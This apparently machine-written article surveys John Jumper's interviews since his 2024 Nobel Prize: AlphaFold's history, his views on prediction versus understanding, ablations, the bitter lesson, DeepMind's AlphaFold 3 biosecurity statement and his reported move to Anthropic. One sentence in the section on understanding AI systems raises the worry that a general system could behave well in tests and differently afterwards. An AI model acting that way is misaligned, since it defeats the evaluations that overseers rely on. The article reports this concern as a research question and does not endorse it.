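# John Jumper's interviews and media appearances since the 2024 Nobel Prize

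## John Jumper's career and the interviews he has given since the prize

John Jumper, born in Arkansas in 1985, led the Google DeepMind team that built AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its chemical building blocks. He and DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for that work. The other half went to David Baker of the University of Washington, who designs proteins that do not occur in nature. Jumper has since given about fifteen interviews and a handful of talks, mostly about AlphaFold and how many other scientific problems might be solved the same way. In June 2026 he announced that he was leaving DeepMind for Anthropic, the company that makes the language model Claude.

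### Proteins, and what it costs to see one

Proteins carry out most of a cell's functions, such as copying and repairing DNA, carrying oxygen in the blood, and letting ions in and out of nerves. Each one starts as a chain of amino acids, which are chemical groups of 20 kinds, in an order set by a gene. The chain then folds itself into an intricate shape, typically of a couple of thousand atoms. Jumper compares this to an IKEA bookshelf that assembles itself as soon as the box is open. He used the comparison in Science Friday's *How Alphafold Has Changed Biology Research, 5 Years On* (2025), a radio interview with Ira Flatow, and again in Machine Learning Street Talk's *He won a Nobel here for AlphaFold. Then he left* (2026), a podcast hosted by Tim Scarfe.

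A protein's shape determines what it can stick to, and therefore what it does. A geneticist may know that a mutation makes people ill but not why, until a picture of the protein shows that the mutation sits where the protein binds to its partner. Drug designers need the picture too, because if a protein is helping a tumour to grow, they cannot easily design a molecule to block it without knowing what the molecule has to fit. The University of Chicago's profile of Jumper, *How an 'accidental chemist' honed his approach at UChicago*, makes this last point.

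In the mid-20th century, the chemical biologist Christian Anfinsen unfolded a cow protein, let it fold again, and found that it always returned to its original form, as Durrani recounts in *How AI protein structure prediction and design won the Nobel prize*, a feature for the magazine Chemistry World. This showed that a protein's sequence alone determines its shape, so in principle a computer could predict the shape from the sequence. But Cyrus Levinthal, a molecular biologist, pointed out that even a short chain has so many possible arrangements that trying them at random, trillions a second, would take eons, even though real proteins fold in seconds. A prediction method therefore could not work by searching through every possibility.

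Meanwhile, biologists measured protein structures experimentally. They had to make enough pure protein, crystallize it (for which no reliable recipe exists), and fire X-rays through the crystal at a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that Jumper compares in size to a small town. He usually estimates that one structure takes a year of a doctoral student's time and about $100,000. These are his own round numbers, and repeating them to Flatow, to Scarfe and to the hosts of TBPN, an online technology show, does not corroborate them. TBPN Digest's *AlphaFold creator John Jumper on turning a 50-year biology challenge* (2025), a summary of the TBPN interview, puts wide error bars on both.

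Jumper likes to illustrate the tedium of waiting for crystals with a line from a scientific paper. TBPN Digest quotes the line as "after more than a year, crystals began to grow". *Folding Into Greatness* (Mihai, 2025), an account of a lecture he gave two weeks later, has "After a worthy year, crystals began to appear". This is evidently the same story, but second-hand reports give his words only approximately.

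### AlphaFold 1, 2 and 3

Measuring protein structures was slow, but scientists continued for 50 years and deposited the results in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. It held about 140,000 structures when DeepMind was building AlphaFold and holds around 200,000 now. Jumper told the Chicago Maroon, the University of Chicago's student newspaper, that it grows by about 14,000 a year, which is very little data by the standards of machine learning.

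People had been writing programs to predict protein structures since about 1970, but for a long time nobody could tell which ones worked, because it is easy to tune a method to get known proteins right. In 1994 John Moult and Krzysztof Fidelis started CASP to test them. Every two years the organisers collect structures that experimenters have solved but not yet published, give out only the sequences, and compare the predictions with the measured structures. The global distance test (GDT) scores each prediction from 0 to 100 by how closely its atoms match the measured ones. Durrani writes that the winners scored between about 30 and 40 for many years.

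DeepMind entered in 2018 with AlphaFold 1 and scored almost 60. The system compared a protein with its evolutionary relatives in other species and looked for correlations that suggest which amino acids sit close together. It then fed these correlations to a neural network that other researchers had designed to recognise images. Several other groups had the same idea. Moult told Durrani that the result was "a surprise, but not one that blew your socks off".

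For AlphaFold 2, in 2020, Jumper's team replaced the borrowed image network with a new one designed around proteins, building in what they knew of evolution, geometry and physics. The program's scores averaged around 90 on the difficult targets, close to what experiments achieve, and the organisers declared the problem "largely solved for single proteins". A prediction takes five or ten minutes. The program also gives a confidence estimate for each prediction, and scientists who need certainty still check the structure by experiment.

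In 2021 DeepMind published the first 350,000 predictions, including one for every human protein, in a free database. A year later it added 200 million more, covering nearly every known protein. More than two million researchers had used the database by the time of the prize, and in June 2026 Scarfe put the number of AlphaFold users at over three million. He also reminded listeners that the database contains predictions and that nobody has measured most of these proteins.

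AlphaFold 3 followed in May 2024. It predicts how proteins bind to DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules such as drugs, which its predecessor could not do. Jumper told Durrani that it was "more hit and miss" on these tasks, mainly because the archive holds fewer examples of them. Isomorphic Labs, part of Google's parent company Alphabet, is trying to use the technology to develop medicines.

### From physics to DeepMind

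At Vanderbilt University, where he earned a degree in physics and mathematics in 2007, Jumper originally wanted to discover laws of the universe, an ambition that slightly worried his parents, both engineers, according to Blanding (2024) in *Boundary-Spanning Genius*. He lost enthusiasm for particle physics because it moved so slowly. In The Vanderbilt Hustler's *Q&A alumnus John Jumper winner of 2024 chemistry Nobel Prize* (2024), he recalled asking when the experiment he was helping with would be switched on. One professor replied that he might be retired by then, and another said he might not be around.

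Jumper went to Cambridge on a scholarship for a doctorate in physics, but he disliked it and dropped it after a year. He then applied for jobs in finance. The hedge fund D. E. Shaw had no job for him but passed his application to D. E. Shaw Research, a group that simulates the motion of proteins on custom-built computer chips. He spent three happy years there, and it was his first contact with biology. "If we do this right, someone goes home from the hospital," he told the University of Chicago's writer about the appeal of the work.

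He went to Chicago for a second try at a doctorate, this time in chemistry. He says he knew nothing about the subject and stayed a week ahead of the undergraduates he was teaching. His supervisors, Tobin Sosnick and Karl Freed, ran a joint laboratory where theorists worked beside experimenters, and Jumper told Durrani he chose it to avoid spending his life in a "computational bubble". He lasted three months doing experiments in another laboratory. The move to Chicago also pushed him toward AI. He no longer had the special chips, so he tried to make up for the lost hardware with better algorithms, as he explained to the Chicago Maroon. His thesis used machine learning to simulate how proteins fold, which is related to predicting their final shape but is a different problem.

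Hassabis had been interested in protein folding since university, and a few DeepMind employees came to it separately. With a free week for their own projects, they searched the web for "grand challenges in biology", found folding on the list, and tried to train an AI to play Foldit, a protein-folding video game from Baker's laboratory. Jumper heard rumours of the project as he was finishing his doctorate and joined in 2017.

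Accounts differ on how soon he took charge of AlphaFold. Durrani says he was appointed shortly after the 2018 CASP, but Jumper has written that Hassabis let him lead the team six months after he finished his PhD, which would be earlier. Either way, he was new to the project. About 15 people worked on AlphaFold full time under him, and they met every day to say what they had done and what they would do next.

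On 9 October 2024, Jumper put his chance of winning the Nobel at one in ten. He had planned to sleep through the announcement but woke up anyway, told his wife that it was evidently not his year, and got the call from Sweden about 30 seconds later. He was the youngest chemistry laureate in more than 70 years.

### The interviews

Jumper gave his first interview within minutes of the prize announcement to Adam Smith, who telephones new laureates for the Nobel Prize organisation. In that call, Nobel Prize Conversations' *First Reactions*, Smith asked mostly about the surprise. The organisation later recorded an official interview and a longer podcast, Nobel Prize Conversations' *John Jumper* (2025), about Jumper's life and how the prize had changed it. These interviews are friendly and useful for biography, and they aren't meant to catch laureates out.

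DeepMind's own podcast warrants more caution. Google DeepMind commissioned *AlphaFold* (2025), according to its credits, and the presenter, Hannah Fry, was interviewing one of the company's most celebrated employees. It is a good place to hear Jumper explain AlphaFold, but it is unlikely to cover what DeepMind got wrong.

Outside journalists were freer to press Jumper. Flatow asked why AI had yet to produce a marketable drug and whether people would have to compete with data centres for electricity. Durrani also interviewed Moult, Baker and several of Baker's colleagues, so his readers can compare Jumper's account with theirs. Forbes interviewed Jumper in October 2024 about the award and the state of AI, according to OODA Loop's *Google DeepMind's John Jumper on winning the Nobel Prize*. Scarfe is harder to place, because he knows machine learning well and got Jumper to explain in detail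 which parts of AlphaFold mattered, but the two had dined together the night before and his admiration is obvious.

Student reporters asked Jumper about mentors, setbacks and what an undergraduate should do next. Vivian Li of the Chicago Maroon asked him directly whether AI could overtake humanity.

Jumper's talks differ from his interviews in that he chose what to say. He gave his Nobel lecture, *Building chemical and biological intuition into protein structure prediction* (2024), in Stockholm. The following summer, he told an audience of young scientists in Lindau that a laureate is "destined to give that lecture for the rest of your career". He was joking, but his later talks and interviews do share much of their material. Y Combinator's *John Jumper* (2025) is a version for people starting companies. He also spoke at the University of Chicago, in *Nobel laureate John Jumper returns to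 UChicago* (2025), and at a symposium in the Swedish embassy in Washington, which Chemistry World covered in *AlphaFold developer says AI is just getting started in science*.

In date order, the main appearances are these:

| Date | Appearance | Format and main subject |
|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2024 | Nobel telephone call, Nobel Prize Conversations | Short call with Adam Smith; the news, AI's role in science |
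| October 2024 | Forbes, via OODA Loop | Magazine interview; the award, the AI landscape |
| Autumn 2024 | Chemistry World, Durrani | Feature with several interviewees; history of structure prediction and protein design |
| 2 November 2024 | The Vanderbilt Hustler | Student newspaper; career, teamwork, advice |
| 8 December 2024 | Nobel lecture, Jumper | Talk in Stockholm; how the team built AlphaFold |
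| 23 January 2025 | Chicago Maroon | Student newspaper, Vivian Li; scarce data, the future of AI |
| 16 June 2025 | TBPN, TBPN Digest | Technology show; drug costs, biotech markets |
| 16 June 2025 | Y Combinator | Talk in San Francisco, released 15 July; AlphaFold's key ideas and impact |
| 18 June 2025 | Nobel Prize Conversations | 44-minute podcast; life and career |
| 30 June 2025 | Lindau lecture, Mihai | Talk to young scientists; AlphaFold 1 to 3 |
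| 18 November 2025 | Science Friday | Radio, Ira Flatow; AlphaFold after five years, drugs, energy |
| November 2025 | MIT Technology Review | Magazine interview; AlphaFold and what comes next |
| 28 November 2025 | Google DeepMind | Company podcast, Hannah Fry; the AlphaFold story |
| 22 June 2026 | Machine Learning Street Talk | 53-minute podcast, Tim Scarfe; AlphaFold's design, prediction and understanding |

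He has appeared on a University of Sussex podcast as well.

### The move to Anthropic

On Friday 19 June 2026, Jumper wrote on X that he had decided to leave Google DeepMind after nearly nine years and would join Anthropic after taking some time to recharge. He credited Hassabis with taking "a real chance" on him. Hassabis replied publicly that AlphaFold had "changed the world". Jumper was a vice president and engineering fellow at the time, according to Singh's Reuters report, *US scientist John Jumper to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic* (2026). Days earlier, Noam Shazeer, a co-leader of Google's Gemini language models, had announced his move to OpenAI. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) describes the two departures as part of a wider contest for researchers.

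None of these reports gives Jumper's reason for leaving, and neither he nor Anthropic said what he would do there. The Next Web's *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic* connects the hire with Anthropic's push into biology; two months earlier the company had paid $400 million in stock for Coefficient Bio, a start-up with fewer than ten employees. Biology is a reasonable guess given his reputation, but his recent work suggests he could work on coding tools. Outlook Business' *Google DeepMind loses Nobel winner John Jumper to Anthropic*, which draws on reporting by Bloomberg, describes him as a key member of the team developing Google's AI coding tools. Google has struggled to sell these tools to businesses, while Anthropic sells its own very well. Interviewers kept asking Jumper about proteins, but by 2026 he was apparently spending at least part of his time on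 coding tools.

The Machine Learning Street Talk episode came out three days after the announcement but does not contain the explanation its title suggests, because Scarfe filmed the conversation beforehand and added his remarks about Anthropic later. The conversation may be much older than the episode. In it, Jumper describes AlphaFold 3 as about a year old, which suggests a recording date in 2025. News coverage since June 2026 appears to contain no interview with him, so his published views on AI date from his time at DeepMind.

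## What he says AI can and cannot do for science

Jumper makes narrower claims for AlphaFold than some of its admirers do. On Machine Learning Street Talk, he described it as a machine that predicts the result of one kind of experiment, the year-long measurement of a protein's structure. "We are not a model of the entire cell," he told Scarfe. He considers this narrowness a strength because researchers can check its predictions against measurements and work out how often it is right, which is much harder to do for a program meant to model life in general.

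He is also restrained about AlphaFold's effect on biology. In his Y Combinator talk, *Nobel Laureate John Jumper*, he guessed that it had made structural biology "five or 10% faster", which he thinks is enormously valuable. He didn't explain how he got that number.

Even knowing a protein's structure tells you less than it seems to, because the usual experiment yields a still picture. *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn't End It*, a magazine feature, points out that tools like AlphaFold cannot simulate how proteins change through time or how they behave inside cells. Some proteins switch between two different folds. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* (2026) reports testing AlphaFold on 92 of these proteins, all with alternative shapes in its training data. The testers generated about 300,000 structures, but the success rate was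 only 35%. On proteins outside the training data, AlphaFold succeeded once in seven attempts. The paper concludes that AlphaFold was recalling memorised shapes.

Seven proteins are too few to give a reliable rate, and memorisation is probably not the whole explanation. Two other researchers, Bryant and Noé, retrained AlphaFold 2 without the alternative shapes, and their version predicted 57% of them correctly, though on a different set of proteins. None of this contradicts Jumper, who claims only that AlphaFold predicts the result of the experiment. But a biologist who assumes the predicted shape is the only one may be misled.

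### Predict, control, understand

Scarfe suggested on the podcast that anyone with a model that can reproduce a phenomenon understands it. Jumper disagreed. He said that predicting means saying in advance what number an instrument will show, and controlling means making it show the number you want. Understanding, he said, also means predicting, but from a set of facts small enough for one person to pass to another, perhaps on an index card.

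By these definitions, AlphaFold predicts and may help with control, but people still have to do the understanding. They can now look for patterns in predicted structures as well as measured ones. Jumper did not discuss what happens if some part of biology has no short explanation. By his definition, that part would be impossible to understand, however well a machine predicted it.

His best example is a human protein called midnolin. Cells usually dispose of an unwanted protein by tagging it with ubiquitin, which marks it for destruction by a molecular machine called the proteasome. *The midnolin-proteasome pathway catches proteins for ubiquitination-independent degradation* (Gu, Nardone and colleagues, 2023) examines proteins that cells make within minutes of a stimulus and then quickly destroy. For each of two such proteins, the team disabled genes throughout the human genome and looked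 for cells in which the protein lasted longer than usual. Both searches pointed to midnolin, which scientists had barely studied. The team then raised the level of midnolin in cells carrying some 12,000 different human proteins to see which ones became less stable. So far, they had used genetics, not AlphaFold, to find out what midnolin does.

AlphaFold helped explain how midnolin causes other proteins to break down. According to Jumper, the biologists ran it on midnolin paired with each of roughly 500 affected proteins. In about 40% of the pairs, AlphaFold predicted that two parts of midnolin would close like a clamp on a short stretch of the other protein. The biologists removed that stretch from about ten proteins, and nine of the ten no longer broke down. The tenth still broke down partially, so they went back to the predictions and found a second place where midnolin could clamp it.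 When they removed that as well, the breakdown stopped completely.

Most of this matches the original paper. Gu and colleagues ran 508 predictions, and 205 of them, or 40%, fit the clamp. But their methods section lists deletions in seven proteins, where Jumper remembered about ten, and the deletions worked in every case they report. The protein with two sites is FosB. Removing its last 101 amino acids, which produces a naturally occurring shorter form, weakened midnolin's binding to it. Also removing a predicted site near the other end "largely abolished" FosB's destruction, which is slightly weaker than Jumper's "completely".

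Jumper left out a stronger test in the paper. The team attached the clamped stretches to an unrelated fluorescent protein, and midnolin then bound that protein and caused its destruction. So the stretches are sufficient as well as necessary for a protein to be destroyed.

The other 303 predictions showed no clamp. Midnolin may hold those proteins in some other way or affect them only indirectly, or AlphaFold may have missed the clamp. The team also inferred midnolin's grip from predictions and mutations, without measuring a structure of midnolin holding its target. Other researchers have still used the idea. *Matrix stiffness induces midnolin-dependent lamin B1 degradation to control myoblast differentiation* reports that AlphaFold predicted the same clamp on another protein, lamin B1, and that midnolin no longer held lamin B1 when the predicted stretch was deleted. *Structure-based engineering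 of the midnolin-proteasome pathway for targeted protein degradation* proposes midnolin as a template for treatments that destroy chosen proteins.

The case fits Jumper's distinction well. AlphaFold produced 508 separate predictions, but not the explanation that would go on an index card: "Midnolin clamps a loose stretch of a protein and takes it to the shredder." Biologists noticed what many of the predictions had in common and thought of experiments that could have proved them wrong.

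In the Y Combinator talk, Jumper said that science is about testing hypotheses, and that scientists can often test one without measuring the protein's structure. He was answering people who sometimes tell him that biologists will now have to measure all the predicted structures to find out which are right. His example was a laboratory at MIT that wanted to change which cells a syringe-like protein injects with other proteins, and had tried more than a hundred methods before running AlphaFold. Jumper didn't think the prediction was especially good, but it showed legs at the bottom of the syringe that looked like the part that recognises cells. The scientists replaced the legs with a protein of their own design and could then inject chosen cells in a mouse's brain. This confirmed the guess about the legs, even if some atoms in the prediction were misplaced.

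### How much the ideas were worth

Jumper told the same audience that a machine-learning project needs data, computing power and research, and that people talk too much about the first two. Every group had the same protein structures. The final training run of AlphaFold 2 took two weeks on 128 cores of Google's AI chips, which he considers within reach of a university. He added that the final run understates the computing a project needs, because most computing goes to ideas that fail. On the podcast he said that a researcher who is wrong nine times out of ten is doing very well.

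To find out which ideas had mattered, the team ran ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system and measure how much worse it gets. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports the results. Many outsiders had credited AlphaFold 2's success to its handling of symmetry. Rotating or moving a protein doesn't change its structure, and a component called invariant point attention built this fact into the network. Jumper said on the podcast that removing the component lowered the score by 2 to 2.5 of the roughly 30 GDT points that AlphaFold 2 had gained over AlphaFold 1. In the Y Combinator talk, he said two or three.

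Jumper expected the published figure to settle the argument, and was puzzled when people kept calling AlphaFold 2 a triumph of symmetry. At least one reader noticed the ablation. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist at Columbia University, discussed it under the first heading of his commentary *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper*, which lists its observations roughly in order of importance.

Symmetry may have contributed more than the two of 30 points that Jumper credited to it at Y Combinator. On the podcast he described an experiment in which the team removed both the symmetry component and "recycling", which feeds a predicted structure back through the network to improve it. Accuracy fell by 12 or 15 points. He explained that the team had solved most problems in two ways, so when one solution was missing the other could make up for it. If so, removing one component at a time understates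 what each can do, and nobody can divide the 30 points neatly among them.

The double ablation supports his broader claim that no single idea explains AlphaFold 2, since even this loss was at most half the gap to AlphaFold 1. He compared the work to baseball, saying the team had hit about 18 doubles rather than one or two home runs. He would give more credit to frame-aligned point error, a way of scoring errors during training. It measures the errors in the positions of all the other amino acids as seen from each one in turn, then averages them. He gave no ablation figure for it, so this is his judgement as the team's leader.

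The ablations also guided the design of AlphaFold 3. After finding that the network used most of its capacity to adjust geometry, the team removed the built-in symmetry and scaled down the part of the network that processes evolutionary data, and this simpler version worked better.

Jumper says that AlQuraishi's laboratory trained AlphaFold 2 on 1% of the available protein structures and that the resulting model was still at least as accurate as AlphaFold 1. He concludes that his team's research ideas were worth as much as a hundredfold increase in data. The podcast transcript gives the numbers as roughly 15,000 structures out of 150,000, which would be 10%. Either he misspoke or the transcription software made an error.

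The experiment is in Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024), in *OpenFold*, and 1% is about right. They rebuilt AlphaFold 2 so that anyone could train it, then trained it on smaller and smaller random samples of the data. The smallest contained 1,000 protein chains, or 0.76% of the total. They scored the results with lDDT, a measure of how well a prediction reproduces the distances between nearby atoms, on which 1 is perfect:

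| System | Training structures | lDDT score |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 1 | more than 100,000 chains | 0.62 |
| OpenFold, smallest sample | 1,000 chains (0.76%) | 0.64 |
| OpenFold, larger sample | 10,000 chains (7.6%) | above 0.81 |
| OpenFold, all data | about 132,000 structures | 0.83 |

AlphaFold 1 was scored on the proteins in the 2018 CASP, while Ahdritz and colleagues tested their models on about 200 proteins from another source. Because the proteins were different and the scores were only 0.02 apart, it is safer to say that the two systems were about equally accurate. In fairness to Jumper, the small models were also at a disadvantage, because the researchers left out a step in which the full system learns from predicted structures as well as measured ones.

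The hundredfold claim needs two qualifications. The researchers cut the number of protein structures, but the models could still use the huge databases of related sequences from other species. And the ideas compensated for the missing structures only enough to match the accuracy of AlphaFold 1. The model trained on 1,000 chains was far less accurate than the one trained on everything, and Ahdritz and colleagues warn that such brief training does not teach a model the rarer structural elements. But the model trained on 10,000 chains was nearly as accurate as the one trained on everything. This is encouraging for scientists in fields with less data, such as RNA, for which the Protein Data Bank held only 1,664 structures.

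### The bitter lesson

Many AI researchers doubt that the benefits of clever, specialised design last. In *The Bitter Lesson*, the best-known statement of their case, the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019) argues that in 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit more computing power have beaten methods that rely on human knowledge. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers first built in what they knew about the subject. This helped for a while, but progress stalled, and simpler systems overtook theirs as computing became cheaper. Sutton recommends building in only methods that can discover things for themselves, above all search and learning. He lists symmetries among the things researchers should stop building in.

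Jumper told Scarfe that he doesn't love the bitter lesson "as people try and apply it", and called AlphaFold 2 its opposite. His team used specialised designs because there were only so many protein structures to learn from. He thinks developers of language models now face a similar limit because the internet is finite. He also thinks it would be a mistake to conclude from Sutton's essay that nobody should research network design.

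Sutton and Jumper disagree less than this suggests. Sutton's argument depends on computing power getting cheaper, and Jumper's depends on data staying scarce. A Go program can generate as many games as it needs by playing itself, but a protein program cannot produce new measurements, however many chips it has. Sutton also accepts that human knowledge helps in the short run, so one success in 2020 can't refute him.

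Some of Jumper's stories support Sutton's argument. His team deliberately didn't tell AlphaFold 2 how far apart neighbouring amino acids are, because it could easily learn the distance from the data. Someone on the team once removed a set of layers of a kind borrowed from image recognition, without replacing them, and the model became more accurate. AlphaFold 3 also did not use the built-in symmetry. Jumper's working rule is to be humble about what to program and what to let the model learn from data, and then to run the experiment. That is a reasonable position, but it isn't really the opposite of the bitter lesson.

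### Language models and broader systems

AlphaFold took a specialist team years to build and solved one problem. Shortly after the Nobel announcement, The Vanderbilt Hustler asked Jumper about the next big challenge. He was confident that AI would make major advances on problems with excellent data, but didn't know whether it would do the same for all the others. He thought that would depend on "more general reasoning systems", and said, "We'll find out in five or 10 years." At about the same time, according to Chemistry World, he told the Washington symposium that he hoped people would come to see AlphaFold as just one of many AI systems that had mattered deeply for biology.

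In June 2025 he told a Y Combinator audience that he expected very broad AI systems, not just a few narrow successes, and that people would find more and more scientific knowledge inside language models. That November he told MIT Technology Review that he expected language models to have a growing effect on science.

On the podcast he said language models had impressed him because they developed many abilities by learning to predict the next word extremely well. Researchers used to think they would have to program in a special place for concepts, or for other things that intelligence seemed to need. The drawback is that each further step of improvement takes several times as much effort as the one before, and he said nobody knew how to get the same abilities with less. Programmers can make up for some weaknesses with extra software, for instance by letting a model keep notes because it has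 no lasting memory, but he said they had not worked out how to train the benefit back into the model.

AlphaFold could do more than Jumper had planned. Two days after DeepMind released AlphaFold 2's code, an outside researcher used it to predict how two proteins join together by entering them with a linking stretch between them. DeepMind was still building a system for that task. Jumper said in the Y Combinator talk that the researcher's approach beat every existing method of predicting how proteins interact. But the new task was close to the old one, since both concerned the shapes of proteins, so this success does little to answer his 2024 question about problems with less data.

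## His answers on general intelligence, risk and AI's effects on society

Interviewers have rarely asked Jumper about the dangers of AI. The most direct question came from Vivian Li of the Chicago Maroon, who asked in January 2025 whether AI could overtake humanity. "I think the question is really one of time and time scale," he replied. He thought people would probably build generally intelligent AI at some point, but said nobody really knew whether it was ten, a hundred or a thousand years away.

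He then contrasted chatbots with AlphaFold. Chatbots do what he called "the most fundamentally human things", which amazes people because they never knew how to program a computer to do them. AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, which people can't do well just by looking at the sequence. He expected many more systems like AlphaFold in science, though "maybe not a totally completely general model".

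Li had asked whether AI might overtake humanity, and Jumper answered by discussing when general intelligence might arrive. Timing is a separate question from safety, since someone who expects general intelligence within ten years may still think it will be safe. In the published answer, he doesn't say whether such a system would be safe or how to make it safe. The newspaper edited the conversation for brevity, so he may have said more, but the published interview moves on to his advice for students.

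On Google DeepMind's podcast ten months later, Hannah Fry played him a clip from 2022 in which he had called current techniques "still far short of a real artificial intelligence", and asked whether he had changed his mind. He said that how far AI systems were from general intelligence was "almost beside the point", and that he cared more about whether people could measure a system's reliability and find something useful for it to do. He recalled that researchers once thought a machine that played chess would more or less have intelligence, but computers became superhuman at chess and that wasn't the path that led to machines that can read and write. He would rather look for scientific problems that AI can solve before anyone builds general intelligence.

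He also joked that Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, had an optimistic name. He was right about the name, since people are still finding harder problems for machines. But scores have risen steeply since early 2025, when Phan and colleagues introduced the exam in *Humanity's Last Exam* and the best model scored 8%. That rise makes the thousand years he allowed for in January 2025 look much less likely, even if passing an exam is no more proof of general intelligence than winning at chess.

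### How far to trust a prediction

Jumper's remarks on responsible AI are mostly about how scientists should use AlphaFold. The introduction to his October 2024 Forbes interview, reproduced by OODA Loop, contains nothing on responsible development. A machine-generated summary of the interview attributes general remarks on ethics to him, but it also gets his age wrong, so it isn't reliable evidence of what he said.

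Jumper told The Vanderbilt Hustler about working with the European Molecular Biology Laboratory to make AlphaFold available. They had to decide how to present its predictions to scientists and how to help scientists use them "well and responsibly". He wanted the predictions to lead to better experiments. On this view, using AlphaFold responsibly largely means not trusting a prediction more than is warranted.

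AlphaFold's confidence scores are meant to help with this. The main one, pLDDT, scores each amino acid from 0 to 100. It estimates how closely the predicted distances to nearby atoms would match those in a measured structure. The AlphaFold database colours each protein by this score, from dark blue for scores above 90 to orange for those below 50.

Suppose a protein has two compact parts joined by a loose strand. The two parts might have pLDDT scores of 95 and the strand 35. A biologist could rely on the shape of each part but should ignore the predicted path of the strand. But they wouldn't know whether AlphaFold had placed the two parts correctly relative to each other, because pLDDT only concerns near neighbours. A second score estimates how far out of place one part would be if you lined up the other with its true position.

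Jumper told Ira Flatow on Science Friday that AlphaFold "says when it's not sure". That is broadly fair, but a low confidence score can have two causes, and the score alone does not distinguish them. Some stretches of protein are naturally floppy, so, as he explained, there is no answer for AlphaFold to give. Others do have a fixed shape, but AlphaFold has trouble predicting it because there are few related proteins to compare, as with viral proteins that evolve very quickly.

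High scores also have limits. Jumper told Fry that AlphaFold is not sensitive to changes in a single amino acid. It may therefore predict much the same shape for a healthy protein and a disease-causing mutant, and a geneticist who relied on the mutant's predicted shape could wrongly conclude that the mutation was harmless.

AlphaFold 3's errors are harder to spot than AlphaFold 2's. Its developers trained it with a method called diffusion, blurring the positions of a protein's atoms so that the network learned to restore them. Diffusion made it easier to handle DNA, RNA and drugs, but Jumper said it also led to more "hallucination of weird stuff". He said AlphaFold 2's wrong answers often looked stupid, while AlphaFold 3's are sometimes plausible. When Fry asked how much people should worry, he replied that scientists are deeply sceptical of their tools and that he hadn't seen "any uptick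 in really bad conclusions". This was his impression rather than a survey finding, and people are most likely to miss errors that look plausible.

Jumper had expected biologists to need years to learn when to trust AlphaFold, but he says they mostly managed it within months. He thinks many looked up their own protein in the database to make fun of the prediction. One asked on Twitter how DeepMind had got hold of a structure that the scientist had solved but not yet published. The database had given that scientist a blind test of AlphaFold, which is better evidence than any assurance from DeepMind.

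Jumper's example of good practice is how two groups used AlphaFold to choose which experiment to do first. They wanted to know which protein on a sperm sticks to the egg. There were about 2,000 candidates, far too many to test by measuring structures, so both groups ran them all through AlphaFold and arrived at the same protein. When they removed or altered it, sperm and egg came close but fertilisation failed.

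### Whether people need to understand the system

Jumper told Fry that requiring people to understand an AI system perfectly before they use it is "kind of a weird demand", and that science has never met it. Early crystallographers weren't sure that a protein in a crystal had the same shape as one floating in liquid. They used the method anyway, and further experiments showed that the shapes were usually about the same. Aircraft engineers know the equations for airflow but still build wind tunnels.

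Jumper said he would love to see much more interpretability research on AlphaFold, meaning the study of what happens inside the trained network. His team used this kind of research to improve the system. But he thinks that someone deciding whether to trust a particular answer should look at the confidence scores, because researchers have checked them against reality.

This argument is convincing for AlphaFold but would be less so for a general system that gives advice or acts on its own, because there is often no agreed right answer to compare with. Safety researchers also worry that such a system could behave well in tests and differently afterwards, which is not a concern with a protein predictor. Fry asked only about AlphaFold, and Jumper did not say whether he would apply the same reasoning to language models.

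### DeepMind's biosecurity statement

DeepMind addressed the risk of misuse when it launched AlphaFold 3 in May 2024, five months before the Nobel Prize. *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3*, by Griffin, Howard and colleagues, sets out the company's position. Jumper is one of its eight named authors, but the text does not show which judgements were his.

They report that DeepMind began considering biosecurity in 2020 and consulted more than 50 experts in fields from virology to national security as it developed AlphaFold. A DeepMind team assessed the risks and benefits of AlphaFold 3 with the AlphaFold team and outside experts, and an internal safety council reviewed their assessment. They concluded that AlphaFold 3 "can be safely released" and would not materially increase risk compared with other available structure-prediction tools.

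Griffin and colleagues distinguish AlphaFold from two kinds of AI that worry biosecurity specialists more: language models, which might give harmful advice to people without much training, and design tools, which might help experts make something more dangerous than what exists in nature. AlphaFold only predicts the structure of molecules that the user enters, and the public archive already contains measured structures of many viral proteins.

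The second distinction is less clear in practice. Jumper told Fry that AlphaFold had been "shockingly transformative" for protein design. Designers can invent far more proteins than they can make, so they use AlphaFold to predict which ones will stick to their targets. Griffin and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaFold helped advance protein design, but they argue that AlphaFold needs a different approach to biosecurity because it cannot design anything itself.

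Their conclusion also depends on what they compared AlphaFold 3 with. If every new system only has to be about as safe as existing tools, small increases in risk could add up without any one release failing the test. Griffin and colleagues give no measurements of how much AlphaFold 3 would help someone with bad intentions, so readers have to take the company's word for the comparison.

As a safeguard, DeepMind blocked a small number of viral protein sequences on AlphaFold Server, the free website that offered most of the system's functions. Griffin and colleagues present this mainly as an experiment in screening requests, with more powerful future systems in mind. They kept the list short because blocking too much would hinder useful research, including work on vaccines. A filter like this affects only people who have to use the company's website.

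### Health and electricity

Jumper usually describes the purpose of his work in terms of health. He told Adam Smith, in the telephone call published by Nobel Prize Conversations, that he could draw "a straight line from what we do to people being healthy". His later examples show a less direct route. Scientists recently used AlphaFold together with blurry microscope images to work out the shape of a protein that carries cholesterol around the body. Jumper told Fry that a drug to block this protein would probably be "really bad", because the body needs to move fatty molecules around. Researchers would have to change what the protein does without stopping it. Jumper blames much of the difficulty of developing drugs on "our grand ignorance of biology".

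Flatow asked whether people would have to compete with AI for electricity. Jumper said language models weren't really his area and answered about AlphaFold. The team trained AlphaFold 3 on about 256 chips, twice as many as for AlphaFold 2 but far fewer than he thinks large language models need. He argued that predicting a protein's structure takes much less electricity than measuring it, because the synchrotrons used for measurement consume enormous amounts of energy.

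Jumper is surely right about a single structure. But nobody was going to measure 200 million proteins, so most of the predictions did not replace an experiment, and some prompted new ones. He said one would have to consider substitution, and referred Flatow to economists for the rest. Flatow was asking whether data centres for language models will drive up demand for power, and Jumper's answer doesn't settle that.

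Flatow did not ask about jobs or education. The Nobel organisation's descriptions of its telephone call and its longer podcast with Jumper mention neither subject.

### Teams, and what a field will accept

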